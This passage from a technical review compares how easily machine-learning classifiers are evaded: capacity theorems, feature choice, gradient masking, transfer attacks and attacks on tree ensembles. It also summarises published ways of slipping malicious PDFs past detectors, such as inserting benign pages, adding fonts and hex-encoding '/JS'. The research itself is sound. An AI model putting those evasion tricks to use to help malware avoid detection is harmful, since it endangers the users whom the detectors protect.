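Now suppose the classifier first rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1. Rounding adds no adjustable parameters and undoes every change smaller than 1, so an attacker limited to such changes cannot affect the output. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a digit-recognition network with fixed thresholds, the network had less capacity but needed far fewer training images to become robust. On colour photographs, the thresholds made no significant difference.

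On the digits, the improvement came from one suitable kind of non-linearity, not from a large amount of capacity. Decision trees have thresholds built in, so on the artificial data a tree that splits every feature at zero would also ignore any change smaller than 1. This protection depends on the gap between each feature's two values and disappears if ordinary inputs lie close to the thresholds.

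### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower limit on the size of a model that fits noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the model's score can change as the input changes. If an input scores 1 and the decision boundary is at zero, the input is at least 1/L from the boundary in L2 distance, so a small L guarantees that evasion requires a large change.

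Take n training examples with d features each, and a model with p parameters. If the model's training error falls below the level that noise in the labels would produce by itself, then L is at least of order

√(nd/p)

The full bound also depends on the noise level and on how far the error falls below that level. With 10,000 examples and 100 features, a model with 10,000 parameters has an L of order 10 or more. The bound falls to order 1 only at about a million parameters, which is n × d.

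The proof starts with a single smooth function. For the data the theorem covers, such as bell-shaped data with many features, the function's outputs cluster tightly around their average. It therefore can't easily output +1 for many random points and −1 for many others, and its chance of matching n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. Unless p is at least about nd/L², probably none of them matches the labels.

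Bubeck and Sellke compared the bound with the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at about 3 million. The bound suggests between 1 and 10 million parameters, if the 784-pixel images effectively have only 15 to 150 dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiments measured changes by L-infinity distance and the theorem uses L2.

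The theorem gives only limited support for large models. It gives a size below which a smooth fit is impossible, but doesn't imply that training a larger model will produce a smooth fit. It also applies only to models that fit the noise, so the limit doesn't hold if training stops before the model does so. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about how the data are distributed and finds that a number of parameters proportional to n, without the factor of d, may be enough. The bound is uninformative for trees because their scores jump at every threshold, which makes L infinite whatever their size.

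### What robustness costs a flexible model

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved that a classifier whose boundary can take any shape has to give up only a limited amount of accuracy to become robust. The tradeoff can be severe for linear classifiers, and earlier theoretical work had constructed problems in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust.

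They compare two ideal classifiers. The first makes the fewest errors on unaltered inputs, and the second makes the fewest when an attacker can move every input by up to r. If the first classifier's boundary is smooth, the two classifiers' regions differ by a distance of at most a constant times r. If it has corners, the limit is a constant times √r. With a constant of 1 and r = 0.01, these limits are 0.01 and 0.1. The result holds for every distance measure that is a norm, which includes L1, L2 and L-infinity but not L0. It requires one class to become steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the boundary.

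"Accuracy" here refers to where the boundary lies, not to the error rate. A classifier whose boundary is close to the best one makes few extra errors, because the inputs it labels differently are almost equally likely to belong to either class. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a low error rate under attack. If the classes overlap, or lie within the attacker's reach of each other, even the best robust classifier will often be wrong.

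The theorem also concerns the best possible classifier, which real training may not find. Morris and colleagues extend it to finite training sets, but this requires at least on the order of 1/r^(Cd) examples, where C is between 1.5 and 3. With only 10 features and r = 0.1, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples. The result removes one objection to flexible models, but doesn't explain why any particular one is hard to evade.

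### Flexible enough to fit the noise

The argument against flexible models is that real training data contain mislabelled and atypical examples, and a flexible enough model fits all of them. To do so, it has to put a small region with the wrong label around each bad example. An attacker can then evade the classifier by moving an input into the nearest such region instead of all the way to the true boundary between the classes.

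Suppose inputs have one feature, with malicious ones spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and benign ones from 0.5 to 1. There are 100 evenly spaced training examples, and five of the 50 malicious ones, well apart from each other, are mislabelled as benign. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so each mislabelled example creates a benign region 0.01 wide. Before any attack, the classifier misses 10% of malicious inputs. An attacker who can move an input by 0.02 can reach one of these regions from 50% of the malicious range, and the true boundary from another 4%. If the classifier instead takes a majority vote among the three closest examples, the mislabelled examples are always outvoted, and the attacker can succeed only from the 4% of the range next to the true boundary.

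This works well with one feature, but is less convincing with many. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that fits any set of labels by placing a smooth bump at each training example:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖)

Here g is 1 at distance zero and falls smoothly to 0 at distance 1. Random points on a sphere with many dimensions are almost always more than 1 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training examples. The function fits every mistaken label exactly without being steep anywhere. It is useless as a classifier, because most new inputs get a score of zero, but it shows that fitting noise doesn't necessarily put wrong labels close to new inputs. Whether it does depends on how the learner behaves between the training examples.

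The kernel experiments are also evidence against a general rule that fitting the data exactly makes a classifier fragile. Yadav and colleagues note that kernel ridge regression was robust on new images even though it fits its training data exactly or nearly so.

A different kind of overfitting appears when the training includes attacks. Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network on altered colour photographs from CIFAR-10. It learned to resist attacks on almost all its training images, but it classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack. It classified about 87% of new images correctly when they were unaltered, so its drop in performance on new images was mostly a loss of robustness.

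They explain this by proving that robustness can require more data than accuracy does. Their model has two classes with bell-shaped distributions, opposite averages and a lot of noise in every feature. In one example, the data has 10,000 features, each averaging +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can take its weights from a single training example and still mislabel fewer than one new input in a thousand, because the noise in so many weights largely cancels out.

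The noise doesn't cancel for an attacker, who can shift every feature in whichever direction lowers the score. A typical input has a score of about 10,000. When the weights come from one example, their absolute values add up to about 40,700, so the smallest L-infinity change that evades the classifier is 10,000 / 40,700, or about 0.25. Averaging 25 examples lowers the sum to about 11,700 and raises the required change to 0.86. With perfect weights, the required change is 1.

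Schmidt and colleagues show that with suitable noise, one example is enough for accuracy, but any learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d to resist a fixed L-infinity budget. This is why noise made the classifier in the numerical example fragile, even though it was linear and had no spare capacity. The theorem can explain why a whole dataset is difficult, but not why one learner does worse than another on it.

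### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are fragile because they are too linear. Researchers had previously suspected that deep networks were fragile because they were extremely non-linear. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), the linear explanation had become generally accepted.

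The argument begins with a linear score. If there are n features whose weights have an average size of m, an attacker who changes every feature by ε in the helpful direction moves the score by

ε × m × n

Changing each of an image's 150,000 colour values by 0.007 is too small a change to see. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5. With random signs, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03 if the weights were equal in size.

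The next premise is that neural networks behave much like linear models. Designers build them from units that are linear over much of their range because such networks are easier to train. If the score is nearly linear around an input, an attacker can calculate its slope once and change every feature by the same amount, each in whichever direction helps the attack. This is the one-step attack that Mądry and colleagues later used.

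Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, using pixel changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. Training the same kind of network on altered digits cut its error under this attack to 17.9%. They concluded that deep networks, unlike linear models, have the capacity to resist the attack, but that ordinary training doesn't make them resistant.

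The sum alone doesn't prove that high-dimensional linear models are fragile, because the original score is also a sum over all the features. If each feature carries strong evidence, the score grows with n as quickly as the attacker's effect on it, and the perturbation needed for evasion stays the same size. The model becomes fragile when each feature carries weak evidence. In the binary data of Schmidt and colleagues, the advantage τ can shrink as the number of features grows without any loss of accuracy, because the larger number of features makes up for the weaker evidence in each. The perturbation needed to evade the linear classifier on a typical input is still only about 2τ, so it shrinks too.

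The evidence that networks are nearly linear is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose scores consist of many linear pieces. The path from an image to its altered version crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction, which the paper presents as a refutation of the linear explanation. However, neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope, so counting them doesn't show how far the score departs from a straight line. Mądry and colleagues found that for small changes, the one-step attack often did nearly as well as a longer search. For large changes, networks trained against the one-step attack had no resistance to the longer search. The linear approximation thus seems useful near an input but unreliable further away.

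Boosted trees are stronger evidence against linearity as a general explanation. Kantchelian and colleagues found them very easy to evade, even though their scores have no slope for an attacker to follow. Near-linearity may make a network fragile, but it can't be the only cause of fragility in classifiers.

### Do more random features help or hurt?

Two studies of random-feature models reach opposite conclusions about capacity. A random-feature model computes many randomly chosen functions of the input and learns only how much weight to give each one. It amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed. Researchers can increase its capacity by adding random features, without changing the inputs.

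Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived an exact formula for the error of random features models under attack. It applies to very large problems in which the numbers of random features N, training examples n and input features d grow in proportion. Error is lowest with unlimited N when there is no attacker, but with a strong enough attacker, adding random features eventually makes the error worse than that of a very small model.

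Their loss under attack shows how extra capacity could do harm. For an attacker with an L2 budget of ε, the worst squared error on an example is approximately

(|y − f(x)| + ε × length of the slope at x)²

A larger model can fit the training data more closely, which reduces the first term on those data, but the attacker benefits if the slope becomes steeper. Hassani and Javanmard make the same point in reply to the argument that smooth fitting requires a large model. They note that a smaller model that doesn't fit the training data perfectly may have a gentler slope.

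Yadav and colleagues found that adding random features usually improved robustness on images of clothing, Japanese characters and digits. Models that approximate the Gaussian kernel became steadily more robust as the number of features grew. With 50,000 features, one such model kept 43% accuracy on clothing at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 27% for the small LeNet network.

The Laplacian kernel was the exception. With squared loss, the robustness of its random-feature models varied erratically as features were added. Those trained with cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression, became more robust, but gradient masking made them look much more robust than they were. One kept 85% accuracy on Japanese characters at 8/255 under an attack that used its gradient, but only 30% under SPSA.

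| | Hassani and Javanmard | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | predict a number that depends linearly on the input | sort images into ten classes |
| Inputs | independent bell-shaped features | real images, with correlated pixels |
| Training | on the worst alteration within a budget | ordinary, with a penalty on large weights |
| Loss | squared error | squared error or cross-entropy |
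| Random features | from far fewer than the training examples to far more | 10,000 to 60,000 |
| Measure | squared error under attack | robust accuracy |

Yadav and colleagues say their results cast doubt on the theory's practical relevance, and suggest that the theory is too pessimistic because it assumes evenly spread, uncorrelated features. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the other differences could matter as much. The standard training sets for these image collections contain 60,000 images. If the models were trained on all or most of them, even the largest model had about as many random features as training examples. The experiments would then provide little evidence about models with far more features than examples, which are the main subject of the theory.

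The strength of the attack also matters. In the theory, the quantity to predict has a standard deviation of 1 before noise, and an attacker with a budget of 1 can move an input far enough to change its true value by one standard deviation. The formula still measures error against the original value. At budgets of 1 or more, trained models of every size did worse than a model that always predicts zero. An attack this strong is a much harsher test than altering a picture of a shirt so slightly that it still clearly shows a shirt.

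Both findings can therefore be correct. To establish a conflict, someone would have to show that random-feature models trained on altered images still become more robust as the number of features rises well above the number of examples.

### What capacity can settle

Capacity limits how robust a classifier can be. If no boundary in a model family stays far from the data, every classifier in that family will be fragile. For linear models, we can sometimes check whether this is the problem by comparing the average change needed to evade a trained classifier with the limit of half the distance between the class means. If the average is close to that limit, only a different kind of model or different features could do much better. If it is far below, capacity isn't the limiting factor, and the learned weights are a more likely cause.

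Flexible models usually have no such ceiling low enough to explain their fragility. The digit-reading network whose accuracy rose from 6.4% under a weak attack to 89.3% under a strong one had the same capacity both times. Parameter count can't explain that difference, or predict whether a large network will be harder to evade than a large tree ensemble.

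## The view that the data and the permitted changes decide

A fourth explanation attributes ease of evasion to the data and the changes an attacker may make to an input, rather than to the trained model's boundary shape, weights or capacity. On this view, evasion depends on which features predict the label, which of those the attacker can change, and how hard they are to change. These vary between datasets, so no learner has a fixed place in a ranking by ease of evasion.

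Suppose each of three features is +1 when it looks malicious and −1 when it looks benign. A decision tree has a single test, on feature 1. A logistic regression computes the score 1.2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and labels an input malicious if the score is positive. The attacker starts with an input whose features are all +1.

| | Attacker can change only features 2 and 3 | Attacker can change only feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
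| Tree with one test | evasion impossible | 1 change |
| Logistic regression | 2 changes | evasion impossible |

The models and their accuracy are the same in both columns, but the order reverses completely. Feature 1 might be a property of a server's reply, which an intruder can't control, or the size of the intruder's own packets, which they can. Differences of this kind could explain some of the reversals between network datasets.

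### Word frequencies and word presence

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, found a reversal of this sort on one set of emails from the Enron corpus. The classifiers used 2,000 words as features, and the researchers attacked each one after ordinary training, before applying their retraining method.

A neural network with three hidden layers was much harder to evade than logistic regression or a linear support vector machine (SVM) when each feature was a word's relative frequency. But it was easier to evade than either of those models or naive Bayes when each feature recorded only whether the word was present.

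There was a second reversal with handwritten digits. In a two-class task, an attacker had to alter a digit beyond recognition to evade the network, but could evade logistic regression while leaving the digit largely readable. Li and colleagues then set a task with more classes, in which the attacker had to pass off a 1 or a 4 as a 2 or a 7. The attacker could evade the linear SVM only by making the digit look nearly like a 2, but could evade the network with much smaller changes. This evidence is weaker than the email result because it consists mostly of a handful of example images.

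The attack also complicates the comparison. The simulated attacker chooses the altered input x′ that minimises

f(x′) + exp(λ√(‖x′ − x‖² + 1))

where f is the classifier's score (positive for malicious), ‖x′ − x‖ is the L2 distance from the original input, and λ sets how expensive changes are. If the best x′ still scores as malicious, the attacker leaves the input alone. To find x′, the attack picks one feature at random, changes it so as to lower the total, and repeats, starting again from several random points. It takes small steps along the slope for continuous features and tries every possible value for discrete ones.

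Because this attacker weighs the score against the cost, rescaling a model's scores can change the result without moving the boundary. Suppose the cost equals the distance moved. If the score falls by 3 for each unit moved, the attacker moves. If the scores are divided by five, the score falls by only 0.6 per unit, which is less than the cost, so the attacker stays put. A network could therefore look robust only because its scores cover a narrow range.

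The search is also more reliable against some models than others. For a linear score on continuous features, the problem has a single lowest point, which the attack finds. A network's score can have many low points, and the attack may stop at a poor one. Some of the network's advantage on word frequencies may therefore come from the search missing easier evasions. Li and colleagues report similar results with other cost functions and with a fixed budget, but they show those results only for binary features.

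### What discretisation does to the attacker's options

Discretising a measurement to 0 or 1 rules out small changes to it. The two linear classifiers from the discussion of boundary shape, one with 100 weights of 1 and the other with a single weight of 10, both required an L2 change of 1 to evade. If every feature can only switch between 0 and 1, the classifier that spreads its weight becomes harder to evade, requiring a change of √10, or about 3.2, while the other still requires 1.

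Recording only whether a feature is present also limits how much an attacker can gain from that feature. Fifty copies of a good word help 50 times as much as one copy against a linear filter that counts words, but no more than one copy against a binary filter, which records only presence. However, the first copy then has the full effect, so an attacker who can insert many different features once each may find the binary filter easier to evade.

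Some features carry no information once they are made binary. No file has a size of zero, for example, so a binary feature for "size is not zero" always equals 1. The attacker can no longer exploit it, but the classifier can't learn from it either.

### One learner, four sets of features

Detectors of malicious PDF files provide the best evidence for the data view, because researchers have tested the same learner on different features with an attack that edits real files. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduced this attack, EvadeML. It randomly deletes, inserts and replaces objects inside a malicious PDF, taking the new objects from harmless files. It then opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, to check that the malware still tries to contact the same internet addresses. The variants that the classifier scores as most benign go on to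 the next round.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues used EvadeML to attack four RBF-kernel SVMs with 100 malicious files. All four were trained on the same collection. Two of the SVMs used structural paths, which describe where an object is in the file's internal tree. The other two used content and metadata, such as the number of fonts and the file size.

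| Features | Values | Number of features | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural paths | present or absent | 6,087 | 84% |
| Structural paths, similar ones merged | present or absent | 961 | 98% |
| Content and metadata | numbers | 135 | 98% |
| Content and metadata | zero or not zero | 135 | 0% |

Without an attack, all four classifiers separated malicious from benign files almost perfectly. The classifiers in the last two rows use the same learner and the same 135 measurements, but converting the measurements to binary values reduced the evasion rate from 98% to zero. Tong and colleagues call this "one of our great surprises".

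An example from Xu and colleagues suggests why. They attacked a random forest that used the same 135 measurements in numerical form. Inserting some pages from a harmless file lowered one malicious file's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The edit changed 25 features, including the number of objects, which rose from 11 to 230, and the file size, which grew from 36,028 to 503,739 bytes. At least 18 of these features were above zero both before and after the edit, so they would not have changed in a binary version.

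Binary features don't guarantee that a classifier will resist evasion, as the first two rows of the table show. An attacker can add a structural path by inserting an object. The zero in the last row applies only to EvadeML, and a classifier that resists EvadeML may not resist other attacks. When Tong and colleagues retrained the two structural-path classifiers on EvadeML's output, both withstood EvadeML almost every time, but they were highly vulnerable to MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose features to add.

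### Superficial features and features that malware must keep

In the pages example, the most influential change raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Most of the malware in the training data had no fonts because its authors had not included any text, while harmless documents nearly always contain text. The forest had learned a real pattern, but a malware author can remove it without changing the malicious code. Xu and colleagues call such features superficial. Even the count of JavaScript keywords was superficial, because the PDF reader they used would run a script without the keyword.

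Their attack got all 500 malicious files past the random forest, and a single edit, inserting a page, was enough for 155 of them. They also reported that all 500 evaded an SVM based on 6,087 structural paths. Tong and colleagues found that a software error had given that SVM the wrong features, and their corrected test produced the 84% in the table. So two very different learners were easy to evade, and both relied on features the attacker could change.

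The SVM's designers had believed it was safe. In their own test, the attacker could only add features, and the number of missed files rose from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But Xu and colleagues found 2,859 variants that evaded the SVM, and 761 of them only added features. The software error casts some doubt on that count.

Variants built to evade the SVM also evaded the forest for 388 of the 500 files, while variants built to evade the forest also evaded the SVM for only two. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to the detectors' features. Editing a file's structure also changes its counts and sizes, but the counts and sizes can change with little effect on the structural paths. This explanation is plausible, but the detectors also used different learners, so the features may not be the only cause.

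Some features are much harder to give up. Tong and colleagues define a conserved feature as one that an attacker can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function. An example is the path to a script that runs when the file opens. To find these features, they deleted each object from a malicious file and ran the result in a sandbox. If the malware stopped working, they put a harmless object in the same place and ran the file again. A feature counted as conserved for that file if both edits broke the malware. They then combined the results from many files and dropped any feature for which the files that could do without it outnumbered the files that needed it by at least three to one.

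Only 8 of the 6,087 structural paths and 4 of the 135 binary content features were conserved. Ordinary training doesn't single them out. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear SVM with a penalty that limited it to eight paths, only three of those were conserved, and the classifier was easy to evade. All eight conserved paths appeared only after they relaxed the penalty enough for the classifier to use 510 paths. Training favors features that separate the classes, and the features malware needs may be common in harmless files too (nearly every PDF has pages, for example).

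An SVM trained on only the eight conserved paths withstood EvadeML every time, but it was too inaccurate to use. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones before any attack. Whether a feature is conserved also depends on the software that extracts it. The PDF format allows hexadecimal codes in names, so "/JS" can be written as "/#4a#53". A PDF reader decodes this, but one of the feature extractors did not. Tong and colleagues rewrote seven names this way and evaded the classifier built on the four conserved content features every time.

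### One irrelevant feature

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) turn the point about superficial features into a theorem. They compare a classifier with an oracle, the process that determines the true label, which for malware could be a sandbox that runs the file. They call a classifier strong-robust if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that are close by the oracle's measure and that the oracle labels the same.

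They show that a classifier can't be strong-robust, however accurate it is, if it uses every feature the oracle uses plus at least one more. The attacker changes the extra feature, which shifts the classifier's score until the label flips. The oracle ignores that feature, so to the oracle the input hasn't changed.

Suppose x₁ is 1 if a file runs a malicious script and 0 if not, and x₂ is its number of fonts. A classifier labels the file malicious if its score, 10x₁ − 0.1x₂, is positive. If all harmless files contain fonts and no malware does, the classifier makes no mistakes. A malware author can still evade it by adding 101 fonts, which lowers the score from 10 to −0.1 without changing how the script runs.

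The theorem assumes that features can take any real value, and the result in the example depends on this. If x₂ recorded only whether the file has any fonts, adding fonts would lower the score to 9.9, and the classifier would still label the file malicious. When features are bounded, one irrelevant feature makes evasion possible only if its weight is large enough. Wang and colleagues also assume that the classifier's label almost never changes between points that are close together in its own feature space.

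A classifier is either strong-robust or not, so the property is of little use for ranking learners. Cutting the weight on fonts from 0.1 to 0.01 would force the malware author to add 1,001 fonts instead of 101, but neither classifier is strong-robust. The theory does fit the experiment with eight conserved paths. A classifier that uses some of the oracle's features and no others is strong-robust but may not be accurate.

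### Constraints on loans, web addresses and patients

Distance in feature space can be a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Tong and colleagues point out that a malware author can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, which is a large change with no effect on the attack, while removing one JavaScript tag is a tiny change that may disable it. Features also depend on one another. An attacker who adds an object to a PDF without removing anything, for example, also makes the file bigger.

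Human attackers may achieve less than either kind of limit allows. Li and colleagues tested an SVM spam filter on emails that volunteers had rewritten to evade it, and the volunteers did much less damage than the automated attack.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) builds such limits into its attack. Its three datasets cover loan defaults, phishing web addresses, and the survival of intensive-care patients. In the loan data, the attacker can't change 19 features that the lender controls. In the phishing data, a hostname can't be longer than the address that contains it. The attack, which has full access to each model, first follows the slope of the model's error, repairing any record that breaks a rule, and then runs a genetic search. Trees have no slope to follow, so the attack uses only the genetic search on them.

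The table shows the percentage of positive cases, such as phishing addresses, that each model caught before and after the attack. STG, RLN, VIME, TabTransformer and TabNet are neural networks designed for tabular data. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are foundation models pretrained on many artificial tables. They make predictions for a new dataset by taking examples from it as input instead of training on it.

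| Model | Loans | Phishing | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
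| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| RLN | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |

Much of the robustness ranking changes with the dataset. RLN ranks last on loans and second on patients. The random forest ranks second on loans and phishing but second to last on patients, where XGBoost overtakes it. Before the attack, the forest detected only half of the positive patients. Under attack, it still detected 22% of those it had originally detected, while XGBoost still detected 44% of its own, so the forest's low initial detection rate doesn't explain why XGBoost overtook it.

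The direct attack overstated the forest's robustness on loans. The same study also tested each model on the records altered to evade the others. Loan applications altered to evade VIME cut the forest's figure to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under the direct attack. The same applications left XGBoost at 10.2%, so the forest's lead on loans came from the direct attack's weak search. On phishing, no transferred attack did more damage than the direct one to either model. The ranking of the two ensembles therefore still reverses between the phishing and patient data.

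### Learners still differ on the same data

Models trained on the same dataset and facing the same attacker can differ widely in how easy they are to evade, so the data and the permitted changes don't explain everything. On the loan data, STG caught 66% of the positive cases before the attack and 53% after it, while RLN fell from 68% to 0%. STG also ranked first on all three datasets, and TabNet ranked last or second to last on each. None of the transferred attacks did more damage to STG than the direct attack, so there is no sign that its lead comes from the kind of search failure that made the forest look harder to evade than it was.

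A supporter of the data view could answer that STG learns which features to use, and may have ignored the ones the attacker could exploit. That would be consistent with the theorem about irrelevant features, but it would make the learner's method of choosing features part of the explanation. The answer also doesn't fit TabNet, which chooses features with an attention mechanism and does badly everywhere. The study doesn't report how heavily each model relied on features the attacker could change, so it can't show whether STG chose safer features or used the same ones more safely.

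In the small example at the start of the section, the attacker's options also determined whether the tree or the logistic regression was safer, but only because one learner relied on a single feature and the other used all three. The four PDF detectors were all SVMs, so they show that features can make a very large difference to how easily one kind of learner is evaded, but not that the choice of learner makes no difference.

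## Whether the rankings survive the strongest attack on each learner

A fifth explanation is that many reported differences between learners come from how well the attack suits each one. Suppose the smallest change that evades a decision tree has size 1, and the smallest that evades a neural network has size 2. An attack designed for networks finds a change of size 2.1 against the network but nothing smaller than 3 against the tree. The tree then looks harder to evade, although a change half as large is enough to evade it.

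If uneven attack strength explains most of the variation in how easily classifiers are evaded, the differences should shrink when every learner faces the strongest attack available. The best test is an exact attack, which always finds the smallest change that evades the classifier. Exact attacks exist for linear models, nearest-neighbour classifiers and trees, but not for large neural networks.

### Trees have no slope to follow

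Most attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the model's score, but a tree's score is flat except where it jumps at a split threshold. Suppose a tree labels a message spam when a feature is at least 0.5, and a spam message has the value 0.501. Lowering the feature by slightly more than 0.001 evades the tree. But the slope at 0.501 is zero, so a slope-following attack leaves the message unchanged, however large a change it is allowed to make. This makes the tree seem harder to evade than it is. The problem is a simple case of gradient masking, and it remains when the scores of a thousand trees are added together.

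Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, warn that people might think trees are more robust than neural networks because a tree's score has no slope. They attacked boosted ensembles of 200 trees, trained on images of digits and clothing, with a method that doesn't use the slope. It picks a direction and uses binary search to find how far the input must move that way before the label changes. It then adjusts the direction to shorten the distance. This works because the distance to the boundary usually changes smoothly with the direction, even where the score is flat. The attack evaded the ensembles with changes that look like faint noise. A much slower exact attack found changes of comparable size.

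A model can also have a slope that is misleading, as in the random-feature models of the Laplacian kernel that Yadav and colleagues tested. These models build their scores from waves with random frequencies, some extremely high, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to how the score changes over a useful distance. SPSA, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs, avoids the problem but is much weaker against other kernel machines. The table shows percent accuracy on Japanese characters at an L-infinity budget of 20/255.

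| Classifier | Unaltered | Slope-following attack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 93.1 | 49.5 | 83.4 |
| Random-feature model, Laplacian kernel | 89.4 | 81.1 | 8.6 |

The slope-following attack alone would put the random-feature model far ahead. Scoring each model by its lower accuracy under the two attacks puts the support vector machine ahead, at 49.5% compared with 8.6%. These figures are still upper limits on robust accuracy, because a third attack might reduce either one further.

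### What transfer between learners measures

Researchers who can't use a gradient to attack a tree often prepare changes to inputs on another model and try them on the tree. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) prepared changes to handwritten digits on a neural network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, then tested each set on all five models.

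The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the altered digits, depending on which model was used to alter them. The neural network was the least vulnerable, misclassifying between 1% and 38%. Digits altered using the logistic regression model fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87% of the time. A vote of all five classifiers still misclassified up to 44% of the altered digits.

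The changes prepared on the network, the logistic regression and the support vector machine had an average L1 size of 11.5%, while those prepared on the tree averaged only 1.05%. Papernot and colleagues could not adjust the tree attack to match the others in size. The attack starts at the leaf the input reaches, looks for a leaf with a different label on a neighbouring branch, and changes only the features tested on the way there. If the changes prepared on the tree rarely fool another model, their smaller size may be the reason.

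The results for large changes are also hard to interpret. Moving every pixel by up to 0.25, as the attack on the network did, can push an image across many of a tree's thresholds even if the direction is poorly chosen, so some of the tree's errors may reflect sensitivity to any large change. The attack also took only a single step along the slope, and a longer search might have fooled the network more often.

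In another experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 digits and tested changes prepared on one model against the other four of its type. At least 94% of the changes transferred between logistic regressions and at least 49% between networks. Transfer between trees was weaker, so trees looked relatively robust here, although they had looked the most fragile in the other experiment. The researchers suggest that trees may resist transfer because they have no slope. A simpler possibility is that the tree attack makes changes so small that they suit only one tree's thresholds, which differ from those of a tree trained on other digits.

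A transfer attack can also work better when the attacker's model resembles the target. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, using 800 queries to train a substitute. Changes prepared on a logistic regression substitute fooled the classifier 96% of the time, compared with 87% for a neural network substitute. Amazon's service used logistic regression, according to its documentation. With 6,400 queries, the two substitutes did almost equally well.

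Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, show how much the ranking depends on the attack. They trained six classifiers to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from accelerometer readings, and used the neural network to craft all the altered readings. The table gives the percentage of altered readings that fooled each classifier on one of their three datasets.

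| Classifier | One large step | Many small steps | A few influential features | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (direct attack) | 94.8 | 99.8 | 82.6 | 100.0 |
| Decision tree | 85.9 | 86.0 | 53.4 | 43.7 |
| Random forest | 86.6 | 89.8 | 35.2 | 30.4 |
| Logistic regression | 86.6 | 84.1 | 51.8 | 15.2 |
| Support vector machine | 85.9 | 84.8 | 38.1 | 7.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.4 | 86.3 | 38.5 | 7.1 |

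The attack that looks for the smallest change fooled the network every time but transferred worst to the other classifiers. It stops just past the network's boundary, and their boundaries are in different places. Of the five transfer targets, the random forest was the easiest to fool with many small steps and the hardest to fool by changing a few influential features.

The attack's success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. On a second dataset, the small-step attack fooled the random forest 86% of the time and logistic regression 81% when any wrong label counted as success. When the attacker needed the label "sitting", the rates were 5% for the forest and 72% for logistic regression.

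These experiments support the fifth view, at least for transfer. The same weakness affected the voting-based attack on network traffic, which tested classifiers outside the vote on changes prepared on other models. Transfer rates help predict what an attacker without access to the target can do, but they are a poor guide to how far an input is from the target's boundary.

### Why the exact attack on an ensemble is hard

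An exact attack on a single tree has to check each leaf only once, but an exact attack on an ensemble has to check combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Ten trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, although many are impossible because they require the same feature to be both high and low.

Kantchelian and colleagues showed that no fast method is likely to find evading inputs for every tree ensemble. They proved that such a method would also solve 3-SAT, where the task is to set variables so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause joins three conditions, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other hard problems.

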